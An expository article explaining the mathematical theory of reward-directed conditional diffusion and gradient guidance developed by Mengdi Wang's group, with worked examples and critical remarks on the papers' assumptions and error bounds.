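# Mengdi Wang's theory of reward-directed diffusion models and gradient guidance

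## Diffusion models, rewards and the problem of steering

A diffusion model is a generative model that learns to turn random noise into data by removing the noise step by step. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way, and researchers use the same technique to produce audio, plans for robots and protein structures. A trained diffusion model produces new samples that resemble its training data, but many users want samples that meet a particular goal better than most of that data does. A reward function gives each sample a number for how well it meets the goal. Since 2023, Mengdi Wang of Princeton University and her co-authors have developed a mathematical theory of how far one can steer a diffusion model toward high rewards and what is lost in the process.

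Protein design illustrates the difficulty, and the papers return to it often. The *ProteinGuide* paper (2025) describes an engineer who wants an enzyme with higher catalytic activity. Such proteins are probably rare in the data behind general-purpose models, so a model that imitates the data will rarely produce one. The engineer therefore measures some proteins in the laboratory and fits a predictive model to the results. Because measurements are expensive, few proteins have labels. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion Model for Data-Driven Black-Box Optimization*, describe a large collection of protein structures of which only a small fraction has been tested in the laboratory. *Steering Generative Models with Experimental Data for Protein Fitness Optimization* considers an engineer with only hundreds of labelled sequences.

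Even a protein with high predicted activity is useful only if living cells can make it, as Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024) point out in *An Overview of Diffusion Models*. A common measure of this is how likely the sequence is to be a natural one. A design that has high predicted activity but resembles no natural protein may well be worthless. *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion* (Yuan, Huang and colleagues, 2023) describes the conflict as the model having to "interpolate" and "extrapolate" at the same time. Asking for a higher reward gives a stronger signal, but it also increases the distribution shift, the mismatch between the training data and the samples the user asks for, which may lower sample quality.

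### The papers and their aims

The series begins in February 2023 with *Score Approximation, Estimation and Distribution Recovery of Diffusion Models on Low-Dimensional Data*, by Minshuo Chen, Kaixuan Huang, Tuo Zhao and Wang. It studies how an ordinary diffusion model, without rewards, learns data with a hidden simple structure. In July 2023 Hui Yuan, Huang, Chengzhuo Ni, Chen and Wang introduced rewards in *Reward-Directed Conditional Diffusion*, which trains a new model on reward labels. The journal version, with Zihao Li and Yinyu Ye as additional authors, followed in March 2024 and added a second kind of label, in which a person says which of two samples is better. In April 2024 Chen and Wang wrote an overview of the field with Song Mei and Jianqing Fan. At the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, Yingqing Guo, Yuan, Yukang Yang, Chen and Wang presented *Gradient Guidance for Diffusion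 Models*, which steers an already trained model with the gradient of the reward.

The 2023 reward paper opens with the problem of making a generative model meet constraints without damaging what the original model can do. Yuan and colleagues give "safety, fairness, physical constraints" as examples. They reduce every such goal to a single number, the reward, and prove their theorems about that number. None of the paper's experiments measures safety or fairness.

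Wang has described these aims similarly in public lectures. In *Unlocking Optimization with Generative AI*, a talk at the University of Maryland, Wang (2023) presented reward-directed diffusion as a tool for optimization and decision making. By 2025 she was also discussing alignment. Wang (2025) wrote in the abstract of her *Eckman Plenary Lecture* that "it is crucial to exert control over the decoding processes", the steps by which a model produces its output, to align large models with user feedback or to maximize real-world objectives. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *A call for built-in biosecurity safeguards for generative AI tools* that developers should build protections against misuse into biological design tools.

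### From data to noise and back

A diffusion model rests on two processes. The forward process gradually destroys a data point. Write $X_0$ for the data point, a list of $D$ numbers, and $X_t$ for its noisy version at time $t$. Then

$$dX_t = -\tfrac{1}{2}X_t\,dt + dW_t .$$

The first term shrinks the data toward zero. The second, in which $W_t$ is a Wiener process (a continuous random jitter), adds noise. At time $t$, the noisy version of a data point $x_0$ is Gaussian with mean $\alpha(t)x_0$ and variance $h(t)$ in each coordinate, where $\alpha(t)=e^{-t/2}$ and $h(t)=1-e^{-t}$. A coordinate that starts at 2 has mean 1.21 and variance 0.63 at time 1, and mean 0.16 and variance 0.99 at time 5, when almost nothing of the original remains.

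To undo this, the model needs the score. Let $p_t$ be the probability density of the noisy data at time $t$. The score is the gradient of its logarithm, $\nabla\log p_t(x)$, a vector that points from $x$ toward more probable noisy samples. Nobody knows $p_t$ for real proteins or images, so a neural network $s(x,t)$ has to learn the score from examples. It does so by score matching, which minimizes

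$$\int_{t_0}^{T}\mathbb{E}\left\|\,s(X_t,t)+\frac{X_t-\alpha(t)X_0}{h(t)}\right\|^2dt .$$

Here $T$ is the time at which the forward process ends, and $t_0$ is a small positive number explained below. The procedure adds a known amount of noise to a clean data point and trains the network to predict that noise, with its sign reversed and its size rescaled. Many clean points could have led to the same noisy one. Under a squared loss, the best prediction is the average of this target over all of them, which equals the score.

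The backward process then runs time in reverse:

$$d\tilde X_u=\Bigl(\nabla\log p_{T-u}(\tilde X_u)+\tfrac{1}{2}\tilde X_u\Bigr)\,du+dB_u ,$$

where $\tilde X_u$ is the sample after generation has run for a time $u$, and $B_u$ is a fresh source of jitter. Generation starts from pure Gaussian noise, puts the network's estimate in place of the true score, and typically takes hundreds of small steps.

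The averaging argument also yields a formula that matters a great deal for steering. Since the score is an average over the possible clean points, one can rearrange it to get the average clean point itself:

$$\mathbb{E}[X_0\mid X_t=x]=\frac{x+h(t)\,\nabla\log p_t(x)}{\alpha(t)} .$$

This is Tweedie's formula, which predicts the clean sample from a noisy one at any stage of generation, with no further training. Suppose the data are one-dimensional and Gaussian with mean zero, and the noisy value at time 1 is 1. If the standard deviation of the data is 2, the formula predicts a clean value of 1.15. If it is 0.5, the prediction is only 0.21, because a noisy value of 1 is then mostly noise.

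### Adding a goal to the score

So far the model only imitates. To steer it, one replaces the distribution of all data with the distribution of data that meet some condition $y$, such as "this image shows a cat" or "the reward of this protein equals 5". The backward process keeps its form, but it now needs the conditional score, $\nabla_x\log p_t(x\mid y)$. Bayes' rule gives

$$p_t(x\mid y)=\frac{p_t(x)\,p_t(y\mid x)}{p_t(y)} .$$

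Take logarithms and then the gradient with respect to $x$. The denominator does not depend on $x$, so it drops out:

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x\mid y)=\nabla_x\log p_t(x)+\nabla_x\log p_t(y\mid x) .$$

The conditional score is therefore the ordinary score, which a pre-trained model supplies, plus a term called the guidance. The guidance points in the direction in which a small change to the noisy sample makes the condition more probable. The practical problem is how to obtain the guidance.

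Classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol popularized in 2021, trains a separate classifier to recognize the label $y$ in noisy data and uses the gradient of its log-probability. The weak point is the classifier, since it is hard to train one on heavily corrupted data, as Chen, Mei and colleagues note. The same recipe works for a numerical reward. In their image experiment, Yuan and colleagues trained a network $\mu(x)$ to predict the reward from a noisy image and treated the actual reward as Gaussian around the prediction, with variance $\sigma^2$. The guidance then becomes

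$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\bigl(y-\mu(x)\bigr)\,\nabla\mu(x) .$$

The push is proportional to the gap between the reward the user asks for, $y$, and the reward the network predicts, so it weakens as the gap closes. A very high $y$ keeps the push strong throughout.

Classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans proposed in 2022, needs no separate classifier. During training it hides the label at random, so that one network learns both the conditional score $s(x,y,t)$ and the ordinary score $s(x,\varnothing,t)$, where $\varnothing$ stands for a hidden label. By the Bayes formula, the difference between the two is an estimate of the guidance. Generation uses the combination

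$$(1+\eta)\,s(x,y,t)-\eta\,s(x,\varnothing,t) ,$$

which equals the ordinary score plus $1+\eta$ times the estimated guidance. With $\eta=0$ this is just the conditional score. Practitioners usually choose a positive $\eta$, which exaggerates the guidance. Chen, Mei and colleagues call this counter-intuitive, because the result no longer corresponds to the conditional score, and yet it improves performance on benchmarks. It also makes the samples less diverse. When they wrote, nobody had a principled method for choosing $\eta$.

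Both of Wang's approaches are based on the Bayes formula. The 2023 reward paper mainly analyses a model that learns the whole reward-conditioned score from scratch. The basic method in the gradient paper keeps the pre-trained score fixed and constructs the guidance term.

### Data on a hidden subspace

A sample can earn a high reward and still be a bad protein or a bad image, so the theory needs a way to say when a sample no longer looks like real data. Both lines of work use the same assumption. Every data point has the form

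$$x=Az ,$$

where $z$ is a list of $d$ hidden numbers and $A$ is an unknown matrix of size $D$ by $d$ whose columns are perpendicular and of length one. The $D$ numbers that describe a protein thus depend on only $d$ underlying ones, with $d$ usually much smaller than $D$. All real data lie on a flat $d$-dimensional surface through the origin, the latent subspace. Yuan and colleagues motivate this with biology: generated proteins have to be similar to natural ones and follow the rules of biology, or they easily become unstable and lose their reward.

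Any sample $x$ then splits into two perpendicular parts, $AA^\top x$ inside the subspace and the off-subspace component $(I-AA^\top)x$. For example, if $D=2$, $d=1$ and $A=(0.6,\,0.8)^\top$, real data lie on a line in the plane, and the point $(1,\,0)$ splits into $(0.36,\,0.48)$ on the line and $(0.64,\,-0.48)$ off it. Real data points have no off-subspace component, so the length of this component measures how far a sample is from the subspace. Assuming a flat subspace is a simplification. It is the easiest special case, and real images and proteins probably lie on something curved.

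Chen, Huang and colleagues proved that under this assumption the score splits as well:

$$\nabla\log p_t(x)=A\,\nabla\log q_t(A^\top x)\;-\;\frac{(I-AA^\top)x}{h(t)} ,$$

where $q_t$ is the density of the noisy version of the hidden numbers $z$. One can see why without the full proof. The forward process adds the same noise in every direction. In directions outside the subspace the data contribute nothing, so the noisy data there are pure Gaussian noise with variance $h(t)$, and the score of such noise is minus the value divided by the variance. Everything the model has to learn about the distribution of proteins sits in the first term. The second term simply pulls samples back to the subspace.

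The backward process pulls the off-subspace component toward zero. Apart from the random jitter, the component changes at a rate of $\tfrac{1}{2}-1/h$ times itself. Since $h$ is always below 1, this rate is negative and the component shrinks. Near the end of generation, when $h$ has fallen to 0.01, the rate is −99.5. The pull grows without limit as $h$ goes to zero, which makes it hard for a neural network to learn. Training and generation therefore both stop just short of zero noise, at the small time $t_0$ in the score-matching formula, and this leaves a little noise outside the subspace.

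The network has to learn the subspace from data, so Chen, Huang and colleagues analysed networks that compress the $D$ inputs to $d$ numbers with a matrix $V^\top$, process them, and expand the result with $V$, much as the networks in practical image generators do. They showed that score matching brings the subspace of $V$ close to the true one, and that with $n$ training samples the error in the score falls at a rate of roughly $n^{-1/(d+5)}$. The result's main strength is that the exponent depends on $d$ rather than $D$. The rate is still slow. With $d=16$, the value in the group's own simulations, halving the bound takes $2^{21}$ (about two million) times as much data, and with $d=64$ it would take $2^{69}$ times as much. These figures come from an upper bound on the error, so real networks may learn much faster.

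Because of this split, the true guidance term $\nabla_x\log p_t(y\mid x)$ lies entirely inside the subspace for any reward and any condition, provided the reward label depends only on the clean sample and independent measurement error. The off-subspace part of a noisy sample is pure noise and carries no information about the clean sample, so it cannot change the probability of any label. A model with the exact conditional score could therefore be steered toward a high reward without leaving the subspace that contains the real data. In practice, the guidance comes from a limited number of labels, an imperfect network or a gradient added by hand, and guidance from any of these sources can point off the subspace.

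## Training a model to generate samples with a chosen reward

Yuan and colleagues use a large set of $n_1$ unlabeled samples and a small set of $n_2$ samples with measured rewards. All the samples come from the same distribution, and each measurement equals the sample's true reward $f^*(x)$ plus independent Gaussian noise. The user chooses a target reward $a$ and wants new samples whose true reward is close to it.

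### The algorithm

The method has four steps.

1. Fit a reward model $\hat f$ to the labelled samples. For a linear reward this is ridge regression, which picks the coefficients $\hat\theta$ that minimize $\sum_i(\theta^\top x_i-y_i)^2+\lambda\|\theta\|^2$. The last term discourages large coefficients.
2. Give every unlabelled sample a pseudo-label, $\hat y_j=\hat f(x_j)+\xi_j$. The small Gaussian noise $\xi_j$, with variance $\nu^2=1/D$, is there only because the proof needs it.
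3. Train a conditional score network $s(x,\hat y,t)$ on these $n_1$ pairs by score matching. The procedure adds noise to the sample but leaves its label alone.
4. Run the backward process from pure noise, with the label input fixed at $a$.

Pseudo-labelling adds no information about the reward, so every error in $\hat f$ carries over to the final model. The unlabelled samples only help the model learn the distribution of real data. Yuan and colleagues analyse training from scratch because it shows clearly how the error depends on the amount of data, though in practice one would often adapt a pre-trained model.

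With a perfect score network, the method would sample from $P_a$, the distribution of real data whose pseudo-label equals $a$. Suppose there are two independent hidden numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, the fitted reward equals the first, and $D=64$. Conditioning on a pseudo-label of 3 moves the first hidden number's mean to 2.95 and reduces its standard deviation to 0.12, but leaves the second with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

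### How the score network finds the subspace

When data have the form $x=Az$, the conditional score is

$$\nabla_x\log p_t(x\mid y)=\frac{1}{h(t)}\Bigl(A\,u(A^\top x,y,t)-x\Bigr),$$

where $u$ is $\alpha(t)$ times the average of the hidden numbers $z$, given the noisy sample and its label. This is Tweedie's formula with a label added. Yuan and colleagues give their network the same shape:

$$s(x,y,t)=\frac{1}{h(t)}\Bigl(V\,\psi(V^\top x,y,t)-x\Bigr).$$

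The encoder $V^\top$ and the decoder $V$ work as they did in the group's earlier networks without rewards, but $\psi$ now also takes the label as input. A shortcut carries the term $-x$ past the encoder, $\psi$ and the decoder. Training adjusts $\psi$ and $V$ while keeping the columns of $V$ perpendicular to one another and of length one.

The network has to learn the subspace, and score matching heavily penalizes a wrong one. Suppose $V$ misses a direction in which real data vary. The decoder cannot produce anything in that direction, so the network's score there is $-x/h(t)$, the correct score for pure noise around zero. For real data, the error is about the size of the data in that direction divided by $h(t)$. This error becomes very large at low noise, and its square, summed over all times down to $t_0$, is of order $1/t_0$. A network with a small loss must therefore have $V$ close to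 the true subspace.

The argument works only if the data vary noticeably in every hidden direction. If they hardly vary in one, a network that misses that direction has only a slightly higher training loss. This is why the smallest variance of the hidden numbers, $\lambda_{\min}$, appears in the denominator of the error bound in the theorem on subspace recovery.

### The assumptions

For their main results, Yuan and colleagues assume that the hidden numbers are Gaussian with mean zero and a variance of at most 1 in every direction. They also assume a reward of the form

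$$f^*(x)=\theta^{*\top}x_\parallel-\ell(\|x_\perp\|),$$

where $x_\parallel$ is the part of $x$ inside the subspace, $x_\perp$ is the off-subspace component, and $\theta^*$ is a vector of length one in the subspace. The penalty $\ell$ is zero inside the subspace and never decreases as a sample moves away from it. Finally, the network class must contain the true score, and training must find the network in that class with the lowest loss.

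The sign of the penalty is inconsistent across versions of the paper. The main text of the 2023 preprint adds the off-subspace term and lets it grow with distance, which would reward leaving the subspace. The preprint's appendix subtracts the term. In the journal version, Li and colleagues require the term to be zero or negative, but their error bound adds it, which would make the bound smaller. By the definition of suboptimality, the penalty has to widen the gap, as it does in the formulas below.

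All real samples lie in the subspace, so $\ell$ is zero on every training sample. No reward model fitted to the labels can estimate the penalty for leaving the subspace, because the labels contain no information about it. The linear reward is also a strong assumption. It can always be raised by moving further in the same direction, which is unrealistic for a property such as an enzyme's activity.

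### How far the samples stray from the subspace

To compare the learned subspace with the true one, Yuan and colleagues use

$$\angle(V,A)=\|VV^\top-AA^\top\|_F^2 ,$$

the sum of the squared entries of the difference between the two projection matrices. It is 0 when the subspaces coincide and $2d$ when they are perpendicular. For two lines in the plane, $A=(0.6,0.8)^\top$ and $V=(0.8,0.6)^\top$, which are about 16 degrees apart, it is 0.16. Their theorem on subspace recovery states that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

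$$\angle(V,A)\lesssim\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{Dd^2+D^2d}{n_1}} .$$

This form assumes that $D$ is at least $d^2$. Yuan and colleagues give the ImageNet photographs as an example, where each image consists of 150,528 numbers and an earlier estimate put the intrinsic dimension at no more than 43. The condition fails in their simulations, where $D=64$ and $d=16$, and the general bound is then twice as large.

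Quadrupling the number of unlabelled samples halves the bound, but the bound starts very high. With the ImageNet dimensions, and ignoring constants, it takes about a trillion images to bring the bound down to 1 on a scale of 0 to 86. Yuan and colleagues did not try to optimize their bounds, and they expect a sharper analysis to improve the dependence on $n_1$.

A second part of the theorem bounds the average length of the off-subspace component:

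$$\mathbb{E}\|x_\perp\|\lesssim\sqrt{t_0D}+\sqrt{\angle(V,A)}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{a^2}{\tau^2}+d}\; .$$

Here $\tau$ is the standard deviation of the true reward among real data, so $a/\tau$ is the number of standard deviations between the target and the average. (Both papers print $\tau$ where this formula has $\tau^2$, but the square follows from the exact Gaussian calculation in the 2023 appendix.)

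The proof splits the off-subspace component into two pieces. One is the part of the sample outside the learned subspace, which is leftover noise with variance of order $t_0$ in each of up to $D$ directions. The other comes from the tilt between the learned and true subspaces. This piece grows with the length of the sample, so the proof multiplies the tilt by the typical length of a generated sample, which increases with $a$.

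### Where the reward falls short

The suboptimality is $a$ minus the average true reward of the generated samples. Write $\hat P_a$ for the distribution the trained model actually produces and $g^*(x)=\theta^{*\top}x_\parallel$ for the linear part of the reward. Under the ideal distribution $P_a$, the average predicted reward is $a$, if one ignores the small labelling noise. Adding and subtracting the same quantities then gives

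$$a-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[f^*]=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[\hat f-g^*]}_{\text{reward-learning error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[g^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[g^*]}_{\text{diffusion error}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[\ell]}_{\text{off-subspace loss}} .$$

Suppose a user asks for a reward of 5. Real samples with a predicted reward of 5 have an average true reward of only 4.6, because the reward model overestimates their rewards. The diffusion model reproduces their distribution imperfectly, which lowers the average to 4.3, and straying from the subspace lowers it to 4.1. The suboptimality is the sum of these three losses, 0.9. Yuan and colleagues' main theorem replaces the first two differences with their absolute values and bounds them.

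The reward-learning error satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{P_a}|\hat f-g^*|\lesssim\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\hat\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{P_a}\bigr)}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d\log n_2}{n_2}} ,$$

where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $xx^\top$ over the labelled samples, plus a small ridge term, and $\Sigma_{P_a}$ is the same average over the ideal distribution. The trace measures how well the labelled data cover the samples the user asks for. If both distributions were the same, it would be about $d$. It becomes large when the requested samples lie in directions where the labelled data hardly vary, or much further out than those data.

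The same expression appears in the theory of off-policy bandits. In a bandit problem, a learner chooses actions and receives a reward for each. In the off-policy version the learner cannot experiment and has only a record of actions that someone else chose, such as a shop's past prices and sales. Here each sample is an action, the labelled data are the record, and $P_a$ is the new way of choosing. Both proofs bound the prediction error for a sample $x$ by a product:

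$$|x^\top(\hat\theta-\theta^*)|\le\|x\|_{M^{-1}}\cdot\|\hat\theta-\theta^*\|_{M},\qquad M=X^\top X+\lambda I ,$$

where the rows of $X$ are the labelled samples and $\|v\|_M=\sqrt{v^\top Mv}$. The factor $\|x\|_{M^{-1}}$ is large when the record covers $x$ poorly. A standard bandit inequality bounds the other factor by about $\sqrt{D\log n_2}$. Yuan and colleagues reduce this to $\sqrt{d\log n_2}$, because the labelled samples vary only inside the subspace. The reward-learning error is therefore as small as if someone had revealed the subspace in advance.

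For the diffusion error, the bound is

$$\bigl|\mathbb{E}_{P_a}[g^*]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[g^*]\bigr|\lesssim S(a)\cdot a\cdot\left(\frac{Dd^2+D^2d}{n_1}\right)^{1/6} .$$

The coefficient $S(a)$ measures distribution shift. It is the square root of the largest ratio, over all networks in the class, between a network's average squared score error on samples with label $a$ and its average squared score error over all the training data. If the squared error at the target can be up to nine times the average, $S(a)$ is 3. $S(a)$ can be small even for rare labels if every network that fits the common labels also fits the rare ones.

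The slow rate of $n_1^{-1/6}$ comes from the choice of the stopping time $t_0$. Stopping early leaves noise in the sample, which distorts the reward by an amount of order $t_0$. A smaller $t_0$ reduces this distortion but requires the score at very low noise, where it is hard to learn, and the resulting error is of order $n_1^{-1/4}/\sqrt{t_0}$. The two errors balance when $t_0$ is proportional to $n_1^{-1/6}$.

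This choice is worse for the off-subspace loss, because the leftover noise $\sqrt{t_0D}$ now shrinks only as $n_1^{-1/12}$. Halving that noise takes 4,096 times as many unlabelled samples. Halving the diffusion error takes 64 times as many, and halving the reward-learning error takes roughly four times as many labels. How much the leftover noise lowers the reward depends on $\ell$, which the theorem does not specify.

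### Neural networks in place of linear models

Yuan and colleagues also prove a version for neural networks. The hidden numbers may follow any distribution whose tails fall off as fast as a Gaussian's, provided they vary in every direction. The reward inside the subspace may be any function with smoothness $\alpha\ge1$, which is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The part of the conditional score inside the subspace has to be Lipschitz, meaning that it cannot change faster than a fixed rate as the sample or its label changes. Up to logarithmic factors, the suboptimality is then at most

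$$S(a)\,n_2^{-\alpha/(d+2\alpha)}+S(a)\,n_1^{-2/(3d+18)}+\mathbb{E}_{\hat P_a}[\ell] ,$$

where $S(a)$ now covers the shift for the reward model as well as for the score network.

The exponents again depend on $d$ and not on $D$, but dropping the linear model greatly increases the amount of data needed. For $d=16$ and a reward with two derivatives, halving the reward-learning part takes 1,024 times as many labels, and halving the diffusion part takes $2^{33}$ (more than eight billion) times as many unlabelled samples. A smoother reward reduces the first number but not the second. No one could collect that much data, so the result shows that the method converges in principle but does little to explain why it might work with realistic amounts of data.

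### Labels from comparisons

People often find it easier to say which of two images they prefer than to give each a score. Li and colleagues therefore also analyse preference labels, for which a person picks one of two random samples. They assume the Bradley-Terry model, under which the probability of choosing $x^{(1)}$ over $x^{(2)}$ is

$$\frac{e^{f^*(x^{(1)})}}{e^{f^*(x^{(1)})}+e^{f^*(x^{(2)})}} .$$

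How often one sample beats another depends only on the difference between their rewards. A sample with reward 2 beats one with reward 1 in 73% of comparisons, and a sample with reward 12 beats one with reward 11 equally often. Comparisons alone therefore cannot determine the reward's zero point, and without one a target such as $a=5$ has no meaning. Li and colleagues assume a linear reward, which is zero at the average sample, and add a technical condition that its coefficients sum to zero.

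Only the first step of the algorithm changes. In place of ridge regression, it picks the coefficients that make the observed choices most probable. The diffusion error and the off-subspace loss have the same bounds as before, and the reward-learning error is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}\bigl(\tilde\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma_{P_a}\bigr)}\cdot\sqrt{\frac{d+\log n_2+\lambda}{n_2}} .$$

The matrix $\tilde\Sigma$ is built from the differences $x^{(1)}-x^{(2)}$, because comparing two nearly identical samples gives almost no information. For numerical labels the numerator was $d\log n_2$, so this bound is formally a little smaller. The proofs differ and both bounds omit constants, so this does not mean that a comparison is more informative than a measurement. Li and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is "almost as good" as learning from numerical labels.

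The conclusion depends on the scale of the reward. Under the paper's assumptions, the reward's standard deviation is at most 1, so most comparisons are between samples with similar rewards, and the outcomes are uncertain. If rewards varied much more, the better sample would nearly always win, and the choices would give little information about how much better it was. People may also choose in ways that no single reward function explains. None of the paper's three experiments uses preference labels.

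Li and colleagues also derive a guarantee of improvement. If the number of labelled samples, $n_2$, grows more slowly than $n_1^{1/3}$, where $n_1$ is the number of unlabelled samples, and the off-subspace loss is negligible, then a target slightly above the average reward of the labelled data produces samples whose true reward is, on average, at least as high as that average. This scaling suggests that 1,000 labels would require well over a billion unlabelled samples. The guarantee is modest, because an accurate diffusion model without steering would reach the same average.

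### Learning without a separate reward model

*Unveil Conditional Diffusion Models with Classifier-free Guidance* (Fu, Yang and colleagues, 2024), which Wang and Minshuo Chen also co-authored, removes the reward model. The method trains one network directly on $n$ samples with measured rewards and hides the label half of the time, as in classifier-free guidance. It then generates samples with the conditional score at label $a$. This corresponds to $\eta=0$, so the theory does not cover the stronger guidance that practitioners prefer.

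The analysis no longer needs a Lipschitz score or a smooth reward function. It assumes instead that the density of the data given the reward is a Gaussian factor times a function with smoothness $\beta$ that never falls below some positive constant. If the true reward never exceeds $L$ in absolute value, the expected suboptimality is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

$$\mathcal T(a)\cdot L\,n^{-\frac{\beta}{D+1+2\beta}} .$$

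The exponent has an extra 1 because the reward label is an additional input. Fu and colleagues prove that no method for estimating a distribution without labels can achieve a better rate than theirs under the same kind of assumption.

Smoothness still matters to the argument. By Bayes' rule, the density of the data given a reward label includes as a factor the probability of that label given the sample. That probability depends on the reward function, so a jagged reward will usually make the density jagged too.

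The bound also lacks two advantages of the earlier method. Every sample needs a label, so unlabelled data don't help. The exponent also contains the full dimension $D$, because a density that is positive everywhere rules out data confined to a lower-dimensional subspace. For $D=64$ and $\beta=2$, halving the bound takes about 24 billion times as many labelled samples. There is no off-subspace loss because the data model has no subspace.

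Like $S(a)$, the factor $\mathcal T(a)$ is a distribution-shift coefficient. It compares the score error at the requested reward with the average error over the training data. Fu and colleagues show that $\mathcal T(a)$ is never larger than the maximum density ratio commonly used in offline reinforcement learning, but their bound does not specify how $\mathcal T(a)$ depends on $a$. Removing the reward model eliminates the error from fitting it, but the guarantee still depends on how well the training data cover samples with the requested reward.

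## Steering a trained model with the gradient of the reward

Training a conditional model requires a large data set and new training for each reward. Many users already have a trained model, such as Stable Diffusion, and a reward function they can differentiate. Guo and colleagues study gradient guidance for this situation. Their theory assumes access to the exact gradient of the true reward $f$ at any point, so it does not account for errors in a learned reward model.

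### Why the raw gradient fails

The simplest guidance is $b(t)\nabla f(x)$, a push of strength $b(t)$ in the direction in which the reward rises fastest. Nothing keeps this direction inside the latent subspace. Proposition 1 of the paper takes the extreme case of a linear reward $f(x)=g^\top x$ with $g$ perpendicular to the subspace. Every real sample then has reward zero, and a sample can earn more only by leaving the subspace. The average off-subspace component $m$ changes at the rate

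$$\frac{dm}{du}=-\Bigl(\frac{1}{h}-\frac{1}{2}\Bigr)m+b\,g .$$

The guidance pushes the sample off the subspace while the score pulls it back. Guo and colleagues conclude that the final samples have an average off-subspace component of $Cg$, where $C$ is at least $e^{-5/2}\approx0.08$ times the minimum strength of the push.

This bound depends on an unusual noise schedule, $h(t)=1-e^{-\sqrt t}$, and the backward equation in the proof omits the change of speed that this schedule requires. With $h(t)=1-e^{-t}$, which matches the equation, a constant push leaves an off-subspace component of only about $0.06\,b\,g$ if generation stops at $t_0=0.01$. This component shrinks to zero as $t_0$ does, because the pull toward the subspace grows without limit. The raw gradient therefore does harm mainly when the push is strong, or when a trained network pulls samples back less strongly than the exact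 score would. The group's simulations show that this happens with a real network.

Even without the subspace problem, the raw gradient is of little use early in generation, because a reward function for images is meant for clean images and the sample is still almost pure noise.

### Scoring the predicted clean sample

To find a better guidance term, Guo and colleagues work out the exact one in a simple case. Let the data be Gaussian and the reward linear, and let the label $Y$ be the reward $g^\top X_0$ plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$. Given a noisy sample $x$, the label is then also Gaussian. Its mean is $g^\top\mathbb{E}[X_0\mid X_t=x]$, the reward of the predicted clean sample, and its variance $\sigma_y^2(t)$ does not depend on $x$. Taking the gradient of the log-density gives Lemma 1:

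$$\nabla_x\log p_t(y\mid x)=-\frac{1}{2\sigma_y^2(t)}\,\nabla_x\bigl(y-g^\top\mathbb{E}[X_0\mid X_t=x]\bigr)^2 .$$

The squared gap on the right is the look-ahead loss. Guo and colleagues use the same expression for any data distribution, with a tunable strength $\beta(t)$ in place of $1/(2\sigma_y^2)$. Tweedie's formula supplies the prediction, so the guidance needs only the pre-trained score network $s$:

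$$G(x,t)=-\beta(t)\,\nabla_x\left[y-g^\top\,\frac{x+h(t)\,s(x,t)}{\alpha(t)}\right]^2 .$$

Computing the guidance takes one forward and one backward pass through the network. In the group's experiments, this raised the time to generate a batch from 2.6 to 4.6 seconds in the simulation and from 4.9 to 15.8 seconds with Stable Diffusion. When the reward $f$ is not linear, $g$ is its gradient at a chosen point, and $y$ is a target for the linear approximation $g^\top x$ rather than for $f$ itself.

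Guo and colleagues contributed an analysis of an existing formula. *Diffusion Posterior Sampling*, a 2022 method for inverse problems such as image restoration, had already used a similar gradient.

### Why this guidance stays in the subspace

Theorem 1 states that $G(x,t)$ lies in the latent subspace for every vector $g$ and every distribution of data on the subspace. The proof inserts the exact score, with its separate parts inside and outside the subspace, into Tweedie's formula. The off-subspace part of $x$ cancels, which leaves

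$$\mathbb{E}[X_0\mid X_t=x]=\frac{h(t)}{\alpha(t)}\,A\,m(A^\top x,t),\qquad m(v,t)=\nabla\log q_t(v)+\frac{v}{h(t)} .$$

Moving the noisy sample off the subspace does not change the prediction, so the gradient of the look-ahead loss has no component in that direction.

By a standard identity, the derivative of the predicted clean sample with respect to $x$ equals $\alpha/h$ times the covariance of $X_0$ given the noisy sample. The guidance therefore points along this covariance matrix times $g$, and it moves the sample only in directions in which the clean sample is still uncertain. Real data do not vary in directions orthogonal to the subspace, so the covariance in those directions is zero, and so is the guidance.

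The proof needs the exact score, because an imperfect network's prediction can depend on the part of $x$ outside the subspace. In the published version, Guo and colleagues write that their guidance preserves low-dimensional structure "for any score and data distribution", which is too strong.

There is one kind of network for which the whole output distribution has a simple formula. Suppose the score is linear in $x$. Training then amounts to fitting a Gaussian with the same mean $\bar\mu$ and covariance $\bar\Sigma$ as the data. By Lemma 3, if $\beta(t)$ takes the value from Lemma 1, the guided samples are Gaussian with mean

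$$\bar\mu+\frac{y-g^\top\bar\mu}{\sigma^2+g^\top\bar\Sigma g}\,\bar\Sigma g .$$

For example, suppose the data have mean zero and variances 4, 1 and 0 in three perpendicular directions, so all real samples lie in a plane. Take $g=(1,1,1)$, $\sigma^2=1$ and $y=6$. Then $\bar\Sigma g=(4,1,0)$, the fraction is $6/(1+5)=1$, and the guided samples have mean $(4,1,0)$. They all stay in the plane, although the gradient points out of it. Their average reward is 5 rather than 6 because the formula treats $y$ as a noisy label, and part of an unusually high label is probably noise. To get an average of 6, a user has to set $y=7.2$.

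The gradient gives all three directions equal weight, but the samples move four times as far in the first as in the second because the data vary more in the first. For a given gain in reward, this keeps the samples as close as possible to the data, with distance measured relative to the data's variance. The point $(4,1,0)$ has a squared distance of $4^2/4+1^2/1=5$, while the point $(2.5,\,2.5,\,0)$ has the same reward but a squared distance of 7.8.

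### Repeating the guidance

For a reward that is not linear, one gradient is not enough, because the gradient changes as the samples move. Algorithm 1 in the paper therefore repeats three steps:

1. Generate a batch of samples from pure noise, without guidance in the first round and with the current guidance after that.
2. Average the batch and compute the gradient of $f$ at the average.
3. Build new guidance from this gradient, a new value of $y$ and the unchanged pre-trained score.

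Only the gradient passes from one round to the next, since every batch starts again from noise. For the analysis, Guo and colleagues use a linear score and choose $y$ in each round so that the fraction in Lemma 3 equals a constant, $1/\lambda$. Apart from sampling error, the mean $\mu_k$ of the batch in round $k$ then follows

$$\mu_{k+1}=\bar\mu+\frac{1}{\lambda}\,\bar\Sigma\,\nabla f(\mu_k) .$$

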